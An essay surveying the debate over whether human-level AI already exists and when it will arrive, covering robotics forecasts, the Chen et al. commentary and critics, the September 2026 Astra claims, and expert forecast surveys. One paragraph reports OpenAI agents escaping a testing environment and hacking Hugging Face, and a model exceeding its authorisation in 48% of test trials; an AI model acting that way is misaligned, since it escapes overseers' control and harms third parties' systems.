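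The evidence for humanoids is thinner. Brooks says that their makers publish videos of robots working autonomously, but that a person operates the robot remotely whenever it handles objects in front of an audience. He says the companies also plan to use remote operators in customers' homes. By the summer of 2026 he had seen no reason to change his mind. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he complains that the "homes" in demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. Brooks isn't a neutral judge, since his company sells wheeled robots to warehouses.

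Walking robots can hurt people when they fall, a danger that has little to do with intelligence. A robot twice as large in every direction has eight times the mass, and Brooks estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. When it falls, that energy goes into its flailing legs. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Lightweight robots are safer but too weak to help an elderly person out of bed.

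### Dates for robots

Few forecasts concern robots at an ordinary person's level, and the AGI forecasts that include a robotic task give a single date for the whole system. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang expect humanoids to perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers "within a few short years". Investors have told Brooks that humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years. The head of one humanoid company predicts that its robots will be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. For comparison, iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, has taken more than twenty years to put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and those are far cheaper and simpler.

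Brooks predicts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he allows that robot hands may improve markedly before then. He also thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. A commenter on his essay, who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot safe enough to work among people in industry. Brooks advised him not to expect one that soon.

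On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions about robots and other subjects, with dates attached, and he has graded them every year since.

| Robot | Brooks's forecast in 2018 | Position in 2026, by his account |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands, generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hoped | Very slow progress with jointed fingers, better suction grippers |
| Finds its way around almost any American home | In a laboratory not before 2026; as an expensive product not before 2030, an affordable one not before 2035 | No laboratory demonstration |
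| Gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| Takes a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | In a laboratory not before 2025; in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |

In 2018 many readers thought he was very pessimistic, but he now thinks he was slightly too optimistic. In 2019 a carmaker and a humanoid robot company released a film of a robot climbing out of a van and carrying a parcel up three steps. Seven years later, he says, robots are not much closer to doing this for real.

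The record is less impressive than it looks, because "not before 2028" counts as correct even if the predicted event never happens. The table is good evidence against people who expected these robots sooner, but it doesn't show that Brooks knows when they will arrive. He also predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would appear between 2023 and 2027. It came in 2023, and he admits he had no idea it would be language models. An equally unexpected advance in teaching machines to handle objects could make his forecast for 2036 wrong.

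## Whether human-level AI already exists

Some people think human-level AI is already here, even without better robots. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* commentary that compares AI to an alien on the radio. They conclude that current LLMs have general intelligence to the extent that individual people have it. Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests).

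### From people to machines

The argument assumes that people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues suppose that Turing would have agreed, but Kenny Easwaran doubts this in the discussion at Daily Nous. Turing had a precise concept of a universal computer, which can do whatever any other computer can do when given that computer's description. It isn't obvious that intelligence has a similar universal form. Human intelligence may just be a broad collection of skills that suit human life. This objection barely weakens the argument, because its conclusion is only that machines have whatever intelligence people have.

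Chen and colleagues describe general intelligence as breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means doing well in them. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think it is enough to have clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.

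According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, Chen and colleagues don't require a generally intelligent system to work like a human brain or to be better than people. It can make mistakes, as experts do in their own fields, and it needn't be able to do everything, because no individual can.

The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test requires. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human has made. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the lower two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. We infer that other people understand from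 what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want us to make the same inference about machines.

The tiers follow the order in which a person would reach them. Someone with an olympiad medal can almost certainly follow a conversation and remember next week what a colleague told her today, so nobody needs to check. A machine with uneven abilities may win the medal but be unable to remember the conversation. The allowance for not being able to do everything doesn't cover this case well either. Most of what the clerk at the builders' merchant can't do is specialised, such as surgery, whereas nearly every adult can remember things they heard last week.

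### Five objections

Critics often call language models stochastic parrots, meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding any of it. Chen and colleagues reply that all intelligence "must extract structure from correlational data". A statistics blogger questions this claim in *To what extent is it true…*, and it does seem too strong. A toddler who keeps pushing her cup off the table is running an experiment, and she learns more from it than she would from watching which things happen together.

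But the objection predicts that models will fail at truly new problems, and the evidence so far goes against this. Even Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who reject the commentary's conclusion in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accept that models have solved some open problems in mathematics. Critics can still argue that models lack understanding, but they then need to say what a model without understanding would do differently.

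Another objection is that language models have no world model, or internal picture of how things work. Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Block's imaginary table of conversations would meet this very low standard, because it includes sensible answers to questions that begin with "what if".

ARC Prize has since found better evidence. While GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, it invented a shorthand for where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned. In one set-up it could also write programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and compare its predictions with what happened. A system that tests its predictions this way has a world model in a fairly strong sense, at least for a small world with fixed rules.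 Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and one of the three critics in *Rumors*, has campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. According to the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called the result "extraordinarily vindicating" but wants to see more.

The objection about agency is that a generally intelligent system must form its own goals. Chen and colleagues agree that current models mostly wait for a user to give them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering correctly but only when asked, and say the oracle would still be intelligent. Will Conner objects that they barely argue for this. He thinks general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals when a situation changes and adapting to reach them.

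In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Information Age reports. Earlier that year, an anonymous commenter who thought talk of AI agency credulous had pointed out that chatbots don't ignore their users or try to inject code into the servers they run on. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's figures in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. Agents can therefore choose intermediate goals that nobody gave them, but they do so to complete a task that somebody assigned. A human clerk also notices without being asked that the hinges are running low, whereas an employer with an AI that only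 answered questions would still need someone to think of the questions.

Chen and colleagues answer the objection about hallucination by pointing out that people also have false memories and state them confidently. Elisa Freschi replies that models make quite different mistakes from people. Another commenter, nikolasdi, describes a difference that one could measure. A philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are unreliable, and her doubts would probably match her actual errors, but nikolasdi thinks a language model's errors are unpredictable.

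There is some evidence that language models are worse than people at recognizing when they might be wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their verdicts often agreed. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold a verdict, while the models gave confident answers even if the material warned of the uncertainty. Newer models may do better. If they don't, the comparison with human false memories is misleading, because a colleague who knows when she might be wrong is much easier to work with than one who doesn't.

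The last objection is that models need an enormous amount of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but the faster learner will be more useful when both have to learn a new game such as Go, and coping with unfamiliar tasks is much of what people mean by general intelligence. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to be able to learn every skill that people can learn, and to do so "as efficiently as a human can".

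Even "efficiently" needs a definition, because the comparison depends on which resource is counted. Astra usually needed fewer actions than people to finish a level, but it cost far more. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The energy a tester's brain used on a game would have cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

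### Flexible competence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the commentary has weakened the definition of AGI. The term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They say some people have since replaced the original meaning of AGI with high benchmark scores, and others with the ability to do a large share of paid work.

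Their history is a little one-sided. Musser found that many people have also raised the standard, until AGI meant something well above human ability. Returning to Legg and Hutter's wording wouldn't settle the question, because it describes a matter of degree and doesn't say what degree counts as AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus himself of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop one definition and then turned to ten harder tasks, several of which seem closer to tests of superintelligence.

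Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a more serious complaint about the evidence. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills and leave out most of the complications around them, and companies have strong financial reasons to train models on similar material. The researchers cite medical studies in which models kept giving accurate answers when key information was missing, yet became unstable after small changes to the questions, a pattern that would be worrying in a doctor. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that even large gains on benchmarks can't show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence if the benchmarks don't test all of them.

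People who doubt that human-level AI exists also cite economic evidence. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and only a minority of firms have reported meaningful returns. This is weak evidence about what models can do, because returns also depend on prices, laws, habits and how quickly firms reorganise.

The same output can come from very different processes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues illustrate this with a 1964 experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then do the same with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly about people.

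Chen and colleagues could accept all of this and reply that we learned the pigeon's limits by observing more of its behaviour, without examining its brain. A pigeon that sorts photographs can't answer a question about one of them, or do most of the other things that people do with photographs. Chen and colleagues' method is likewise to collect more behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that the extra behaviour has to come from real situations that developers haven't prepared for, and that olympiad problems and short conversations don't qualify.

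### The shop with imitation fruit

Tim Maudlin, another of the philosophers at Daily Nous, thinks that even good behaviour doesn't justify inferring that an AI is intelligent. When we infer that a stranger is intelligent, we are looking for the best explanation of what she says, and we already know that she has a human brain, grew up and went to school, and isn't reading the answers off a phone. Maudlin compares this to recognising fruit in a grocery shop. A quick look is normally enough, but it wouldn't be if you learned that the shop might stock skilful imitations. It would be silly to call this caution a bias against imitations.

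Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the odds that a stranger is intelligent are 99 to 1 before she speaks, and that an hour of sensible talk is 20 times more likely if she is intelligent than if she is not. After the hour, the odds are 1,980 to 1. For a machine that engineers have trained to produce such talk, a sceptic might start at 1 to 99 and count the hour as only 3 times more likely if the machine is intelligent, because the training could explain the talk either way. He ends at 3 to 99, or about 3%. Two people can hear the same conversation and reasonably draw opposite conclusions, so Maudlin is right that knowing how someone produced an answer is evidence.

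Suppose the machine also does four unrelated things that its training doesn't easily explain, each 5 times as likely if it is intelligent than if it isn't. The sceptic's odds then rise by a factor of 5⁴, or 625, to about 19 to 1, a 95% probability that it is intelligent. Chen and colleagues could say that their tiers are meant to work this way.

Maudlin wouldn't accept that reply. When another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough on its own, he said no, because the look-up table could produce good output without any intelligence. He added that language models prove such a system needn't be bigger than the visible universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

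Maudlin counts a system as intelligent if it does something "appropriately similar" to what people do. This comes close to requiring the same mechanism, and he admits that we don't understand how people do it. Bergen says much the same about the models, whose abilities emerged in ways nobody can explain in detail. Maudlin's judgement therefore rests mostly on how people and models came about. He would more readily call a silicon-based alien intelligent, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. But evolution is only a clue to how the alien thinks, and the alien might think less like us than a machine trained on our books does. Examining a system's internal workings would give better evidence, and researchers have begun to do that for tasks such as addition.

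### The announcements of September 2026

The argument became much more public when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might look back on roughly this time, and perhaps this model, as the moment when AGI was created. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he thought Astra qualified but left it to readers to decide.

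OpenAI has published two definitions of artificial general intelligence. Its charter describes autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere it describes systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the second definition refers to, what the systems have to be smarter at, and with which tools.

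In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" that people define in their own ways, and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He didn't claim to be applying either definition strictly. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, Brockman said that whether a system stores memories in its network or writes them on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues, who give no credit for memories kept in notes, would disagree. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here.

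In his announcement on 6 September, Jensen Huang congratulated OpenAI, mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors used to train Astra, and promised 400,000 more, but he didn't define AGI. He had made a similar claim in March, based on an unusual standard. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI was already here. He didn't say in the September post whether Astra had met that standard. Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Huang sells the processors, which is a good reason not to treat his word as evidence, but his claim could still be true.

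AGI Society tried to supply the missing test by checking Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. These include the Coffee Test (making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen), the Robot Student Test (earning a degree) and the Employment Test (doing the jobs that people are paid for). The comparison found many benchmark results and large gaps. The only evidence for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, came from earlier GPT models. Marcus and Miles Brundage have proposed ten tasks, and count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

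AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems, since the total doesn't show that any one system can do all of them. For example, within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it.

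When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI, so it isn't changing its standard by declining to call Astra AGI.

### One system and eight standards

Applying each standard to Astra shows how much of the disagreement comes from the standards.

| Standard | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| General rather than built for one purpose | Yes |
| Broad, deep competence like an individual's (Chen and colleagues) | Probably, since they thought earlier models had it |
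| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown, and much paid work is physical |
| Builds a billion-dollar company (Huang in March) | No evidence |
| Acquires any human skill as efficiently as a person (ARC Prize) | Shown only for small games, counting actions |
| Stays flexible and reliable in new real situations (Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | Not shown |
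| Works in a way appropriately similar to people (Maudlin) | No, in his view |
| At least matches the median adult on every cognitive ability | Not shown |

The easiest standard to meet comes from the writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026). Sloan says that AGI is here because every earlier AI was trained for one purpose and language models turned out to be general. Somebody who denies that Astra is AGI because it can't learn a job over several weeks is using the word in a different sense, so they aren't contradicting him.

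*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a definition, because people vary so much and fail at tasks that are trivial for machines. That seems right if the phrase is used without further detail, but the comparison can still be true or false once someone specifies which people and which tasks.

Asking what each side expects to happen, without using the words "intelligence" or "AGI", shows what is left of the dispute. Chen and Maudlin could watch Astra for a year and agree about everything it did. They would still disagree about whether to call it intelligent, because Maudlin cares how it works and Chen does not require it to work like a brain. How similar Astra's workings are to a brain's is a factual question, but the answer would matter only to Maudlin.

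Chen's and Quattrociocchi's groups both describe general intelligence as flexible competence, so they disagree more about the facts than about the definition. If Astra did the clerk's job for a month and the firm then changed its forms, suppliers and returns policy, Quattrociocchi and colleagues would expect Astra's work to get markedly worse. If Astra coped about as well as the clerk, their case would be much weaker. If its work collapsed, that would count against Chen and colleagues, who claim that these models can do more than perform well in examinations.

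Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, has made a prediction that is easier to check. He told Information Age he was confident that someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. Finding one wouldn't refute Chen and colleagues, who allow for such gaps. But failure at a cognitive task that the median adult can also do would be enough to show that Astra doesn't match the average human.

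## When forecasters expect it

Nobody has shown that Astra matches the median adult on every cognitive ability, so the date of such a match is still a forecast. Forecasts of human-level AI range from next year to the next century. They vary partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because hardly any two groups have answered the same question.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series of surveys. It asks people who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will reach human level. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The 2024 results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), but the answers, the newest in the series, predate GPT-5.

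The Forecasting Research Institute runs the expert panel that gave 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys tracking the beliefs of computer scientists, economists and technologists. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and later see how well it scored. The AI Futures Project is a small team best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the team's newest dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

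The inventor Ray Kurzweil has kept the same forecast longer than anyone else. In 1999 he predicted human-level machines by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake for charity.

| Who and when | What has to exist | Compared with | Body? | Who answered | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | Typical human, presumably in that profession | Not stated, though many professions are physical | 170 AI researchers and theorists | 2040 |
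| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Human workers | Yes, by implication | AI researchers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Human workers | Yes, by implication | AI researchers | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Every task, as above | Human workers | Yes, by implication | AI researchers | 2042 |
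| AI Impacts, 2024 | Any occupation, as above | Human workers | Yes, by implication | AI researchers | 2098 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | System that outdoes professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 90th-percentile professional | No | Experts | 2050, if most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": four tests, all on a computer | Varies by test | No | About 1,800 forecasters | 2028 |
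| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General AI": four harder tests, one with a robot | Varies by test | Yes | About 1,900 forecasters | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | No | The project's own forecasters | Around the end of 2027 |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | Computer that passes a Turing test of two-hour interviews | Human volunteers | No | Kurzweil | 2029 (his date for the event, without a probability) |

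Metaculus has to state its conditions exactly because someone will eventually have to judge whether they have been met. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a typed Turing test at the standard required for the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs. It must get 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences like "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where you need common sense to tell what "it" refers to. It must also reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

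To count as "general AI", a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges do their best to expose it and may send pictures and sound. It must also average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, solve 90% of a set of programming problems like those used in job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a model Ferrari from the instructions in the box.

An average human would fail this. When the exam's designers tried it on ordinary people they had recruited online, those people got about 35%.

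### The wording nearest the average human

Müller and Bostrom's question comes closest because it is the only one in the table that mentions a typical human. But it covers only "most" professions, and a machine could do those without learning the way the clerk at the builders' merchant does or being able to pass for her. They remarked that such a machine could very likely pass a classic Turing test. That may be true, but judges were mistaking language models for people well before any machine could do most jobs.

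No major survey covers when a machine will be fully indistinguishable from a person. The closest is an informal poll from a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, whose results Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers. It asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said in more than fifty years and another 50 said never. They were people from the field, and the best-known of them had founded it. The poll deserves limited weight because it predates the developments that changed recent forecasters' minds, but it suggests that people expect "every aspect" of human intelligence to be much harder for machines than "most professions".

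Forecasts for the higher bars still help date AI that matches the average human. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do it at least as well as the median adult. So an ability match can't come later than HLMI in AI Impacts' sense, and anyone who accepts 2042 for HLMI should expect the ability match by then. This reasoning doesn't apply to a mechanism match, which might never come. It also doesn't quite work for forecasts that leave out physical tasks or cover only "virtually all" cognitive tasks, because the tasks left out might be ones every adult can do.

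Lowering the bar seems to bring the date closer. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. The median answer therefore falls in the three-to-five-year bracket, or roughly 2029 to 2031, about twenty years before the expert panel's date. The Cybernews poll also differed in its sample, a small group of researchers who chose to fill in an online form. More than half of them thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, which is surprising given such early dates.

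### One survey, two dates

The two dates from the 2023 AI Impacts survey are 69 years apart, although both came from the same pool of researchers. Some were asked about every task and others about every occupation.

The date for occupations should logically be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues say the date for occupations is later because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition on AI Impacts' wiki requires only that machines "could be built" to do the work, not that they be deployed. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large.

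One possible reason is that the people who got the occupation question had just been thinking about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Obstacles come to mind more easily for a surgeon or a kindergarten teacher than for "every task." If so, it isn't obvious which of the two dates deserves more trust. The later one reflects more thought about details, but people who think hard about the details of a job may also underestimate how general a new technology can be.

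A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which there is a 50% chance, and others for the chance by a given year. A perfectly consistent person would give matching answers, but people who name a probability imply later dates than people who name a year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. The move from 2047 to 2042 between the last two surveys is smaller than that, but it may still be real because both surveys used the same mix of questions.

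The change over the whole series is too large to be explained by wording. The HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, when it would have fallen by only eight if the researchers had kept to their first date.

### How a forecaster gets a year

There is more than one way to turn many people's forecasts into a single year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes the procedure for the AI Impacts data. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then uses judgement both to fit a smooth curve through each person's three points and to combine all the curves into one.

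Suppose three people think about 2040. The first gives a 60% chance that HLMI will exist by then, the second gives 50%, and the third, who thinks the whole idea is fanciful, gives 1%. The middle person's 50% year is 2040, so a headline could say 2040. But the average of the three probabilities is only 37%, so an analyst who averages the curves will report a later year. AI Impacts averages the curves, while Müller and Bostrom took the middle year. Their respondents' mean year was 2081 rather than 2040, because people could answer with any year up to 5000 and some of them used the freedom. (Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% chance, and the calculation left them out.)

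The hardest weakness to fix in surveys is the selection of respondents. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and three of them gave median dates between 2048 and 2050. The fourth, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, gave 2040. They made up 72 of the 170 respondents, enough to bring the overall median down to 2040. Only about one in ten people invited to the 2024 AI Impacts survey replied. Its authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

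*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own present work by 2030, compared with only 5% of American workers. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, since Anthropic employs many programmers and the other workers include roofers and nurses. They can't both be right about the Nobel-level discovery. Anthropic's staff know more about the models, which might make their forecast count for more, but they also have more reason to believe in the models.

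Trend extrapolation relies on measured growth rather than opinion polls. The forecaster picks a measure that has been growing steadily, decides what value would count as the milestone, and extends the trend to that value. Suppose AI now makes programmers twice as fast, and a company would no longer need them if that factor reached 17. The gain over normal speed then has to grow from 1 to 16, which is four doublings. That would take 16 months if the gain doubles every four months, or 32 months if it doubles every eight. If the true endpoint is a factor of 65, the gain needs six doublings, which would take two years at the faster rate. An error in the endpoint has a limited effect because exponential growth soon covers the difference, but an error in the doubling time changes the whole forecast in proportion.

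No such line has a point that marks the average human. On METR's chart of time horizons, for example, no task length corresponds to the capability of a median adult. The line may also measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these projections with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI manages far shorter jobs in real research than the benchmarks suggest, because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark and so favour tidy ones. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart implied. Naam treats this as a refutation of the charts, but it covers four months at one company, so it seems more like a strong reason to distrust them.

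Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, so it can take in surveys, trends and recent news. It also scores its forecasters, which gives them a reason to be careful. But they are predicting when a question will resolve under specific rules. The question on "weakly general AI" has four requirements, including a Turing test modeled on a defunct contest and playing an old video game under particular restrictions. Language models may be able to meet all four long before anyone checks, or a company may build a system for the purpose that nobody would call general. The 2028 date therefore depends on both AI progress and when someone runs the required tests. Forecasters are scored only after a question closes, so nobody yet has a score for predicting AGI.

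### What a 50% year leaves out

The expert panel gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the panel's conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the date at 2057 or 2058. A news report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore gives a date about seven years too early by the experts' own figures. The panel's conditional 25% by 2039 likewise becomes 20%.

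Conditions like this are common. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the AI Impacts questions assume science continues without major disruption. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A reader who thinks a war or a pause is likely has to adjust the forecast dates to be later.

A similar problem arises when the claim has several parts. The claim about the average human covers the stockroom as well as the invoices, so it needs both reasoning and robotics. Suppose a forecaster gives each a 50% chance by some year. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is

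0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

or 25%. If they are fully linked, so that whatever brings one brings the other, the chance of both is 50%. It can't be higher than that, because both can't be more likely than either alone.

Progress in AI for knowledge work and progress in robotics are probably partly linked. The same companies and chips serve both, and a machine that could do AI research could work on robot controllers too, but robots also need motors, touch sensors and recordings of physical work. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, in Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. If robots as handy as an ordinary person had the same odds, and the two were independent, each would need about a 71% chance for the chance of having both to reach 50% (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5). On a straight line between Alexander's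 two dates, that happens around 2043, so requiring a body would delay a match with the average human by about nine years.

Alexander also distinguishes between when AI could do the work and when it actually does. He gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of these jobs and AI actually doing half of them. The builders' merchant may keep employing its clerk for years after a machine could have replaced her, so her still having a job would be weak evidence that the forecast had failed.

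### The record so far

Turing expected that by about 2000, a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would fool average interrogators in at least 30% of five-minute games. Ordinary home computers had roughly that much memory by 2000, but no program that ran on them could sustain a conversation. GPT-4.5 easily met his condition in 2025, in Jones and Bergen's games. Turing was right about how much memory computers would have, but the program came about 25 years later than he expected, and he may well have greatly underestimated the hardware it would need.

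Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. This still wasn't true by 2026, 41 years after his deadline. He had seen computers prove theorems and play passable chess, and it was natural to suppose that they would soon be able to do easier things too.

Not everyone shared Simon's optimism. Müller and Bostrom describe an early-1970s poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to reach "intelligence at adult human level". Only 1% chose ten years. So Simon's optimism isn't good evidence that experts always expect human-level AI too soon, although the most quotable ones often have. Müller and Bostrom also mention a joke, with some research behind it, that the predicted date is always about 25 years away. Their own respondents predicted human-level AI in 27 or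 28 years, and the 2026 panel predicted it in 24.

Experts have erred in both directions on narrower milestones. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when a machine would do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian students. The median answer was 2050. In late 2025, about 25 years ahead of that forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop assistant by about 2022. Robots do fold laundry now, but four years after that date no independent test has shown them meeting that standard.

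The 21 respondents to a survey at a 2009 conference gave 2040 as the date for passing the Turing test, according to Müller and Bostrom. As with the Putnam competition, the forecast was too late, though that judgment depends on the version of the test. In the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, longer than any game in the Finnish experiment. At least two judges must take the computer for a human, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of the three people. By November 2026 nobody had won the bet. Kurzweil's date of 2029 looked very optimistic when he made the bet, but it now falls between the two Metaculus dates.

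The forecasts that have been checked most thoroughly looked a single year ahead. At the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI a year later for the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, compared all their answers with what happened.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
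| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
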